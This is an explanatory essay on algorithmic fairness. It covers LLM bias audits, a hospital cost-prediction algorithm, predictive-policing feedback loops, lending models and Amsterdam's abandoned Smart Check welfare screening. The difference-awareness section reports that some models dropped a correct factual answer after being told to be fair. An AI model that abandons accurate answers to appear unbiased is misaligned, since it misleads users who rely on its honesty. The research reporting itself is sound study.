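In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they applied ten audit methods to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer current. The models mostly chose women when they had to choose between equal candidates, but still tended to follow stereotypes about men's and women's jobs when they wrote freely. Eight of the ten methods detected bias, but the methods agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased. Each method used only 12 to 40 test items, so larger tests might agree somewhat better. For now, an employer can't rely on one audit to find the least biased model.

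Results also depend on how the auditor signals a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), by Tonneau and colleagues, compared such signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that their study used 14.8 million prompts and found that signals of the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways.

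Random variation can look like bias too. A model may score the same résumé differently on two occasions. Morla and colleagues show that even if names have no effect, the range of scores across six groups will average about 2.25 times the difference between two repeated runs, because six random numbers usually span a wider range than two. In an early draft, they mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias. After correcting the error, they analyzed 7,909 decisions by four models and found a small effect in hiring, in which white men's names received the lowest scores.

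### When a model should distinguish between groups

Name-swap tests are based on the assumption that a fair model would ignore the name. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness sometimes requires taking a person's group into account. US law, for example, requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, and a model that ignores religion would miss the difference.

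Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They wrote eight new tests with 2,000 questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95 percent on two popular older tests but rarely above 75 percent on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognizing legitimate differences. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed their answer after being told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they should not have. These results come from ten models tested in late 2024, which developers have since replaced.

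In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran four of the tests again on ten models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. They asked each model to decide first whether the situation justified treating the groups differently, and then to answer the question. Models recognized legitimate differences best with this method in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, which suggests that they can often tell when a difference matters but don't do so by default. But even giving a model the correct answer to the first step sometimes failed to improve its final decision.

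The correct answers in these four tests are themselves moral judgments. In one test, the correct answer is to support greater efforts to recruit Black Americans as college teachers, where they are underrepresented, but not as sewing machine operators, where they are not. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the first answer. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against averaging scores across the tests and let users choose the tests that fit their purpose and values.

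## What the system is taught to predict

A model can satisfy all three group measures and still be unfair, because the measures only compare its predictions with the outcome someone chose for it to predict. Suppose a clinic wants to give extra care to its sickest patients and trains a model to predict who will have high medical bills. Groups A and B have 100 patients each, and 20 people in each group will have high bills. The model picks out exactly those 40 people, so it has equal selection rates, no errors and perfect calibration. But 20 people in A are seriously ill, compared with 40 in B, and half of the seriously ill patients in B have low bills because they can't get to a specialist. The clinic therefore gives extra care to every seriously ill patient in A but only half of those in B.

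### Health costs as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented this problem in commercial software at a large US teaching hospital. The software helped choose patients for a program that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

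The software predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores to the health records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

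As a prediction of cost, though, the score was close to calibrated. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 in the following year and white patients $34,059. But hospitals and doctors spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible reasons for the spending gap, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, patients' distrust of doctors, and how doctors treat patients.

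The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
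| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost raised the Black share of selected patients from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers started with the original software's selections and replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the predictions covered, which no model could have had in advance. The smaller rise is therefore a better guide to what changing the prediction target can achieve.

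Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 29.2 percent if the patients with the worst predicted health had been enrolled.

Cost looked like a reasonable target because the program was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

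The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. When the study came out, they were still developing a version for general use.

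Later researchers have looked for ways to detect or limit the problem with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify the least biased of several targets from only 1,024 patients' records, although it can choose only among outcomes that someone has recorded. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept cost as the target but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs, leaving only current health. They compared this simpler model with one that used all the inputs, on a synthetic version of the hospital's data. At every program size, the simpler model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

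### When labels record past decisions

A model learns from recorded outcomes, called labels. Many labels describe what an official did, which depends only partly on what the person being assessed did. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for instance, learned from investigators' verdicts, and both sides in the COMPAS dispute counted re-arrests. A model that predicts re-arrest accurately may still predict crime poorly. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, argue that developers should establish whether a model predicts what they think it does before asking whether it is fair.

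Police policy can change the number of arrests enormously. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites research on New York, where arrests for public marijuana possession rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their enforcement strategy. The highest proportion of these arrests took place in mostly Black and Latino neighborhoods. A model trained on the later records would have learned a lot about where police focused their enforcement.

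More information can make a model that predicts arrests a worse guide to who will commit crimes. Suppose Sam and Lee have two past arrests each. Sam has committed four offenses in a neighborhood where police make an arrest for half of all offenses, and Lee has committed ten in one where they make an arrest for only a fifth. If each man's future offending falls halfway between his own past and an average of four, Sam will commit four more offenses and Lee seven, but Sam can expect two more arrests and Lee only 1.4. A model that knows where they live will correctly predict more arrests for Sam, and a judge who reads its score as a risk of crime will detain Sam, even though Lee will commit more offenses.

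Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved when it is better to leave such an input out. Suppose that, among people whose other inputs are the same, this input tends to rise with the recorded outcome but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the model's prediction is linear in the input, dropping it makes the model more accurate about the true outcome, even though the model becomes less accurate about the recorded one.

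Nobody can check how a feature such as neighborhood relates to crime without a record of who committed crimes. The researchers had 25,918 real felony cases but no such record, so they had to simulate who went on to commit crimes. Leaving out the neighborhood helped when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, but hurt when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more.

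### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts learn only whether the people they release reoffend, employers see only the work of people they hire, and welfare offices find errors mainly in the files they investigate. The missing outcomes matter more because institutions don't choose at random whom to release, hire or investigate.

In a hypothetical court, two groups of 100 defendants each include 20 people who would reoffend if released. The judge releases everyone in group B, but only the 50 defendants in group A who have family support, which the court's files don't record. Five of those 50 reoffend, whereas 15 of the 50 kept in jail would have done so. The recorded reoffending rate among those released is therefore 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B. A model trained on these records that can tell the groups apart will rate B as twice as risky, because the judge was more lenient toward it. The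 model's scores will also look calibrated to an auditor, who has the same records.

Institutions can fill some of the gap by making a few decisions at random. A bank can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and a welfare office can investigate a random sample of claims. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, note that this raises ethical concerns in some cases, such as deciding bail by a coin flip.

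### When decisions produce the next round of data

Two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records show 11 offenses in the first and 10 in the second. Each week, software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offenses, and the officers record one more there. After ten weeks the count is 21 to 10, and after a year it is 63 to 10. The second district's count stays at 10 because the patrol never goes there, although officers would have found just as much crime if they had.

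Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this idea on drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold forecasts of where crime would occur. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

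The algorithm, trained on the police records, would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into it. Its forecasts concentrated more and more on the places it had already targeted.

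This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021), a news organization, notes that it used none of the forecasts that police departments actually received. Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replies that the researchers chose drugs because a health survey was available for comparison. It adds that the feedback result does not depend on the survey, since targeted patrols would skew even a representative record. The Markup later analyzed real PredPol forecasts and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighborhoods the software targeted and those it did not. That finding is consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't prove one, because crime may also have differed between those neighborhoods.

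### How to correct the loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) showed in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a less extreme policy than sending every patrol to the top district can also fail. They modeled police records as an urn of red and black balls, one color for each district. Each day the department draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that color.

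When the two districts have equal crime, the police never learn this, because the share of red balls settles at a random value whose odds depend only on the starting number of each color. With 11 red and 10 black, the first district's share of patrols averages 52 percent but could easily end up at 40 or 65.

When crime rates differ, the result is worse. Let x be the share of patrols that go to district A, and let λA and λB be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each district. A's share of newly recorded crimes is then

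xλA / (xλA + (1 − x)λB)

If a patrol is even slightly more likely to find crime in area A than in area B, A's share of recorded crime will be larger than its share of patrols. Because patrols are assigned according to those records, A's share of patrols keeps rising until it gets all of them. For example, if the chances are 11 percent in A and 10 percent in B, A should get about 52 percent of patrols but ends up with every one.

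The remedy is to discard a share of the crimes officers find in each area equal to the share of patrols sent there. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the department ignores 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in B. When a share x of patrols goes to A, the expected number of new records is x(1 − x)λA for A and (1 − x)xλB for B, so the records have the same ratio as the true crime rates, λA and λB. In a simulation of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the uncorrected urn sent all patrols to an area that should have had 56.7 percent, while the corrected urn settled close to the right share. The same filter worked on PredPol's algorithm without any change to its code, although the results were noisy.

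Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If these reports have half the weight in the data, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60 percent of patrols, close to the correct figure.

This assumes that visits and residents' reports reveal crime at its true rate. If officers search harder in one district, the correction will preserve that bias. Residents' willingness to report crime also varies. Isaac cites a study in which a 10 percent increase in police officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 percent rise in the rate at which people reported household thefts. Another study found that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighborhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Software that relied on calls might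 then have sent those neighborhoods too little help.

The best field evidence on arrests is more reassuring. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of target areas from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using reported crimes rather than arrests. The ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

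PredPol's founders ran that study, as The Markup notes, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing. It suggests that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves. The study is weaker evidence against a slow feedback loop, because the algorithm days and analyst days were in the same divisions over the same months, so a growing distortion in the records could have affected both.

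### Fairness constraints that help or harm over time

Decisions also change the people they are made about, so a constraint that looks fair on today's data can leave a group worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, using a model of lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at an 80 percent chance of repayment. In a disadvantaged group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 percent chance and 50 have a 50 percent chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants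 first.

| Loans to the group | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|
| 20 (the bank's own choice) | +7 |
| 50 | +8.5 |
| 80 | +1 |
| 100 | −4 |

A constraint that raised lending from 20 to 50 people in the disadvantaged group would help that group. But if the bank approved 80 percent of a much larger and richer group, requiring equal selection rates would push it toward 80 loans in the disadvantaged group, which would then gain less than with no constraint.

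Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal selection rates or equality of opportunity can make a group's average score rise, stagnate or fall. In some settings, equal selection rates lower the average score and equality of opportunity does not. A bank that maximizes profit without either constraint never lowers the average score, as long as every loan that is profitable for the bank also helps the borrower on average. The case for these constraints is stronger when the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because its own threshold is then too strict.

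Their model looks one step ahead and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. Valdrighi and colleagues ask what happens when applicants return and the bank faces a population shaped by its own policy. They find that a policy that gives more weight to fairness can then be better for the bank too. If the policy never lowers any group's acceptance rate, this happens when lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the bank than refusing them would. If the policy does refuse more people in the advantaged group, the bank has to gain more on one group than it loses on the other.

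They also warn against measuring success by accuracy. A lender's predictions can become more accurate because its decisions have made applicants less creditworthy, and therefore easier to refuse correctly. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, are more hopeful. In their model of repeated selection, simple policies that invest in people can eliminate long-run gaps between groups with little loss to the institution.

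### What better data can and cannot fix

Better targets and corrected data sometimes solve these problems, which defenders of prediction can describe as problems of measurement. The hospital already had records of illness, so the developers could change the target without inventing a new statistical method. A welfare office that investigates random claims can learn how common errors are, if its investigators judge everyone by the same standard. A police department knows where it sent its patrols and can adjust for that.

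Even the improved health target probably retains some bias. A chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and patients who have trouble getting care are likely to have more undiagnosed illness. Counting illnesses is much better than counting dollars, but it may still understate these patients' needs.

For many crimes no unbiased record exists, because victims often don't call the police and officers don't see everything. Surveys can help with some offenses, as in Oakland, but they rarely show what a particular defendant did. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a smaller sample where possible, and otherwise testing a model under a range of plausible assumptions about how the records differ from reality. If the model's ranking of people changes across these assumptions, more arrest data won't show which ranking is right. Coston and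 colleagues would then have the institution ask whether to use a predictive model for this decision at all.

Even a perfect record of need could be the wrong thing to predict, because the people at greatest risk are not always those whom an intervention helps most. The hospital's program was based on the assumption that they are. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions should judge a system by its effects on people's lives, since accurate predictions may not improve those lives. They cite a study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on students' success. To find out whom a program helps, an institution has to compare similar people who did and did not receive it, ideally by assigning some places at random.

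## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam tried to guard against many of these problems when it developed Smart Check, the program that screened its welfare applications in 2023. The city consulted academics and benefit recipients, tested the model for bias, tried to correct the bias it found, and ran a pilot before deciding whether to adopt it. It also gave the model's code to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the newsroom's tests themselves and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that, as far as the newsroom knows, this arrangement was the first of its kind. Independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still fairly rare, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes, and few other cities have documented a failure so well.

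### What the city built

Caseworkers already screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer, better-aimed investigations. It mainly wanted to keep recipients out of debt, since people who receive too much have to pay it back, according to *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) in the newspaper Trouw. According to a prediction in one internal document, Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year.

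The developers left postcode out of the model's 15 features because it could act as a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns how each feature on its own raises or lowers the score and then adds up the effects. An official can therefore see what pushed an applicant's score above 0.56. But this does not show how often the model is wrong across a whole group, so the city also had to test for bias.

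The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labeled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", a judgment the city admitted was open to interpretation. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in ordinary screening. The training data therefore made suspicious applications look far more common than they were.

### One model, opposite verdicts

Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The base rates in the last row follow from the other figures.

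| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Base rate (investigation-worthy) | 60% | 47% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on selection rates and false positive rates. Among applications that did not deserve investigation, the model flagged 44 percent of those from non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent of those from Dutch applicants. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, so the model would seem biased against Dutch people if judged only on precision. As with COMPAS, both calculations are correct, and because the two groups' base rates differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy every measure of fairness.

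The city chose the measure in the fourth row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Both count the people wrongly flagged, but the share divides them by everyone in the group, while the rate divides them only by those who did not deserve investigation. So

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, but 70 percent more likely according to the false positive rate. Lowering the non-Dutch share to 13.70 percent would have met the city's own standard, but a non-Dutch applicant who did not deserve investigation would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one.

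The two measures differ much less when few applications deserve investigation. With base rates of 5 and 9 percent, for example, equal shares would make one group's false positive rate only about 4 percent higher than the other's. The city's choice is therefore more reasonable for everyday screening than the table suggests.

Officials chose this measure because they wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. They thought comparing the share of flags that were wrong focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. Their measure is also easier to calculate, because an office has to check only the applications it flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

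### Reweighting the records

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports found that, overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

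The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some records count for more than others when the model learns. Suppose the records cover 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The developers could use these weights:

| | Records | Weight of each | Weighted total |
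|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to treat features associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of trouble. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four kinds of record in the same directions. The finished model still did not use nationality, but the developers needed nationality data to set the weights.

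If past investigators were too quick to find fault with immigrants, reweighting helps offset their bias. But if the groups really did differ, it makes the model understate the difference. Nobody can tell from the labels which is true, because the same investigators produced them.

The method worked by the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed substantially more between groups, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

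The original model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, as a spokesperson later confirmed. Lighthouse Reports presents this as an unavoidable trade-off between groups, which seems too strong. The impossibility theorem concerns conflicts between measures of fairness, and it doesn't require parents to lose when immigrants gain. The city might have found weights that helped both groups if it had tested for both.

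Amsterdam could not have tested for bias against every group, though. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials that a model could be fair to immigrants on average and still be unfair to immigrant women. If the city fixed that, the model might still be unfair to immigrant women in certain postcodes. Each division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect.

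### The pilot

Before the pilot, the city's internal tests showed a 20 percent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city said that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still includes that claim, but now lists the program as "out of use".

According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot ran from June to August 2023, although the register gives April to July. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

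The model also failed at its main task. It increased the number of investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. The city would have had little reason to keep it even if it had treated every group equally.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 euros for the consulting firm Deloitte.

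### Why the results changed

The excess of flags has a plausible explanation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because far more of the training cases than of the real applications were investigation-worthy. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7 percent of real applications deserve investigation, that the scores were calibrated on the training cases, and that suspicious applications look the same in both. The odds that an application scoring 0.56 deserves investigation are then

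(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9 percent. Flagging people at that level makes sense only if missing an incorrect application is about ten times as bad as investigating a correct one. That is hard to reconcile with the city's wish to spare people needless investigations. Under the same assumptions, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56 percent chance.

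A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Reweighting was meant to lower the scores of people with a non-Western nationality, and it may have lowered them too far if new applicants differed from the people in the old records. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias between men and women also reversed, and the developers did not reweight by sex.

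Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, a gap of about 22 percent. A gap at least that large would arise about 8 percent of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The actual counts may give stronger or weaker evidence, but a three-month pilot in one city can't measure such differences precisely.

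When the city reran its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split of the records into training and test sets. Some figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were similar.

### Were the caseworkers fairer?

The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which institutions rarely do before they automate. The test showed that the caseworkers were biased against women and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Smart Check's errors in the pilot therefore showed the same biases as those of the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

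It is unclear whether the pilot model was more or less biased than the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the usual screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center story says a caseworker reviewed the same applications at the same time. If so, a direct comparison should be possible, but neither account gives the figures.

All these comparisons depend on officials to decide which flags were wrong. If investigators find fault more readily with immigrants' applications, fewer of the flags against immigrants will count as mistakes, and the screening will look biased against Dutch people even if it isn't. There is some reason to worry about this. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the national benefits agency, UWV, which found that its fraud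 unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. That doesn't show that Amsterdam's investigators did the same, but the city's totals can't rule it out.

### The welfare recipients' objections

The city presented its plan in 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the developers to use fewer variables and drop age. But its members still opposed the project, and after six months they stopped taking part. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later cited the council's "valuable input" as an example of citizen participation, without mentioning that the council had asked the city to end the experiment.

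The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city could answer that Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and that caseworkers already screened everyone. This is a fair reply to the figure, but not to the wider objection to scoring every applicant, which would apply even if the model were accurate and unbiased. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) similarly argues that risk profiling in general threatens the presumption of innocence, privacy and the right to social security.

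Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would hide behind the software and that its mistakes would be harder to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the existing process discriminated too, adding that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the amount of paperwork recipients had to submit.

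### The officials' defense

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too emotional about benefits ever to accept Smart Check. He also defended the project as an experiment that the city was prepared to abandon. The pilot served that purpose, since the city found the problems within months and stopped. De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted about another year to test and improve the model. They might have fixed the threshold fairly easily, but they would have had to keep testing on people who needed the money, without knowing why the bias had reversed.

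Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that by stopping the pilot, the city chose to return to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, and points out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. They are right that the old process needed attention, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. But their objections are a better argument for correcting the caseworkers' bias than for keeping Smart Check, which performed no better than the caseworkers did.

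Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI again to evaluate welfare applicants. De Zwart thinks the city should have looked for different people, and asks why it doesn't build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

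## Who is left out

Hans de Zwart suggested that Amsterdam look for residents who qualify for welfare but have never applied. No comparison of error rates would reveal these people. An office can also overlook a small group whose members belong to larger groups with good average results. Errors in its records can also lead it to refuse people who qualify. And when many institutions use the same software, they may all refuse the same person.

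### Subgroups that averages hide

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that looks fair by sex and by race but is extremely unfair to groups defined by both. In a version with 400 people, the system flags every man in racial group A, every woman in racial group B and nobody else.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
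| Group B | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A system can flag half of each sex and half of each ethnic group, yet flag some combinations of sex and ethnicity more often than others. An auditor who compared only the totals would report equal selection rates. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen without anyone intending it. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) cites a study of software that reads chest X-rays. Across all patients, the software ranked ill patients above healthy ones more than 90 percent of the time, but it missed disease most often in patients who belonged to several minority groups.

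No imperfect system can be fair to every conceivable group. The people it wrongly flags are a group too, and its false positive rate for them is 100 percent. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from protected attributes, such as women over 60 who were born abroad. For each of these groups, they require that

group's share of the population × gap between the group's flag rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

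where γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. In the table, each of the four subgroups makes up a quarter of the population and has a flag rate 50 percentage points from the overall rate, so the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A similar formula for false positive rates counts only people for whom the outcome is false.

Weighting by size leaves very small groups unprotected. With a limit of 0.01, the rate for a group that makes up a quarter of the population may differ from the overall rate by at most 4 percentage points, but the rate for a group that makes up 1 percent may differ by any amount. Kearns and colleagues accept this drawback because a sample contains too few members of a tiny group to estimate its rate reliably.

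Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations and 20 produce more than a million. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a badly treated group is equivalent to the familiar learning problem of predicting the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. In the example above, a person's sex alone predicts flags no better than a coin flip, but sex and ethnicity together predict every flag. If a model can predict decisions better than by always guessing the more common one, the rule it has learned identifies a group that the system treats differently.

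Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient method finds such a group in every case, but ordinary learning programs often succeed in practice. The auditor needs to know people's protected attributes, which many offices don't record, but doesn't need the system's code or its other inputs.

The same search can help train a fairer system. One program proposes a model, a second finds the group with the largest weighted gap, and the first adjusts the model to shrink that gap. Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 US communities. They trained models to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime, treating 18 attributes related to race as protected. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The fairest model was wrong about 21 percent of the time and had almost no weighted gap in false positive rates for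 any group the search found.

The most accurate model was wrong about 12 percent of the time and had a weighted gap of 0.025. A gap of that size could mean that a set of low-crime communities making up a tenth of the data had a false positive rate 25 percentage points above or below the overall rate. The researchers tested the models on the data used to train them, so the models would probably do somewhat worse on new communities.

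### Calibrating many groups at once

Calibration has a similar weakness, because a score can be right on average for a large group and wrong for the people within it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes multicalibration, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap and need not involve protected attributes. The collection might include every group an analyst can define by combining four facts from the file.

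Multicalibration would stop Corbett-Davies and Goel's hypothetical bank from scoring applicants only by neighborhood. The bank gives everyone on the east side a risk score of 20 percent, which is calibrated even though 60 percent of the applicants there have a risk of only 5 percent and the rest have a risk of 42.5 percent. If the collection of groups includes east-side applicants with good finances, a multicalibrated score has to be close to 5 percent for them, and the bank can no longer use their neighborhood to justify refusing them.

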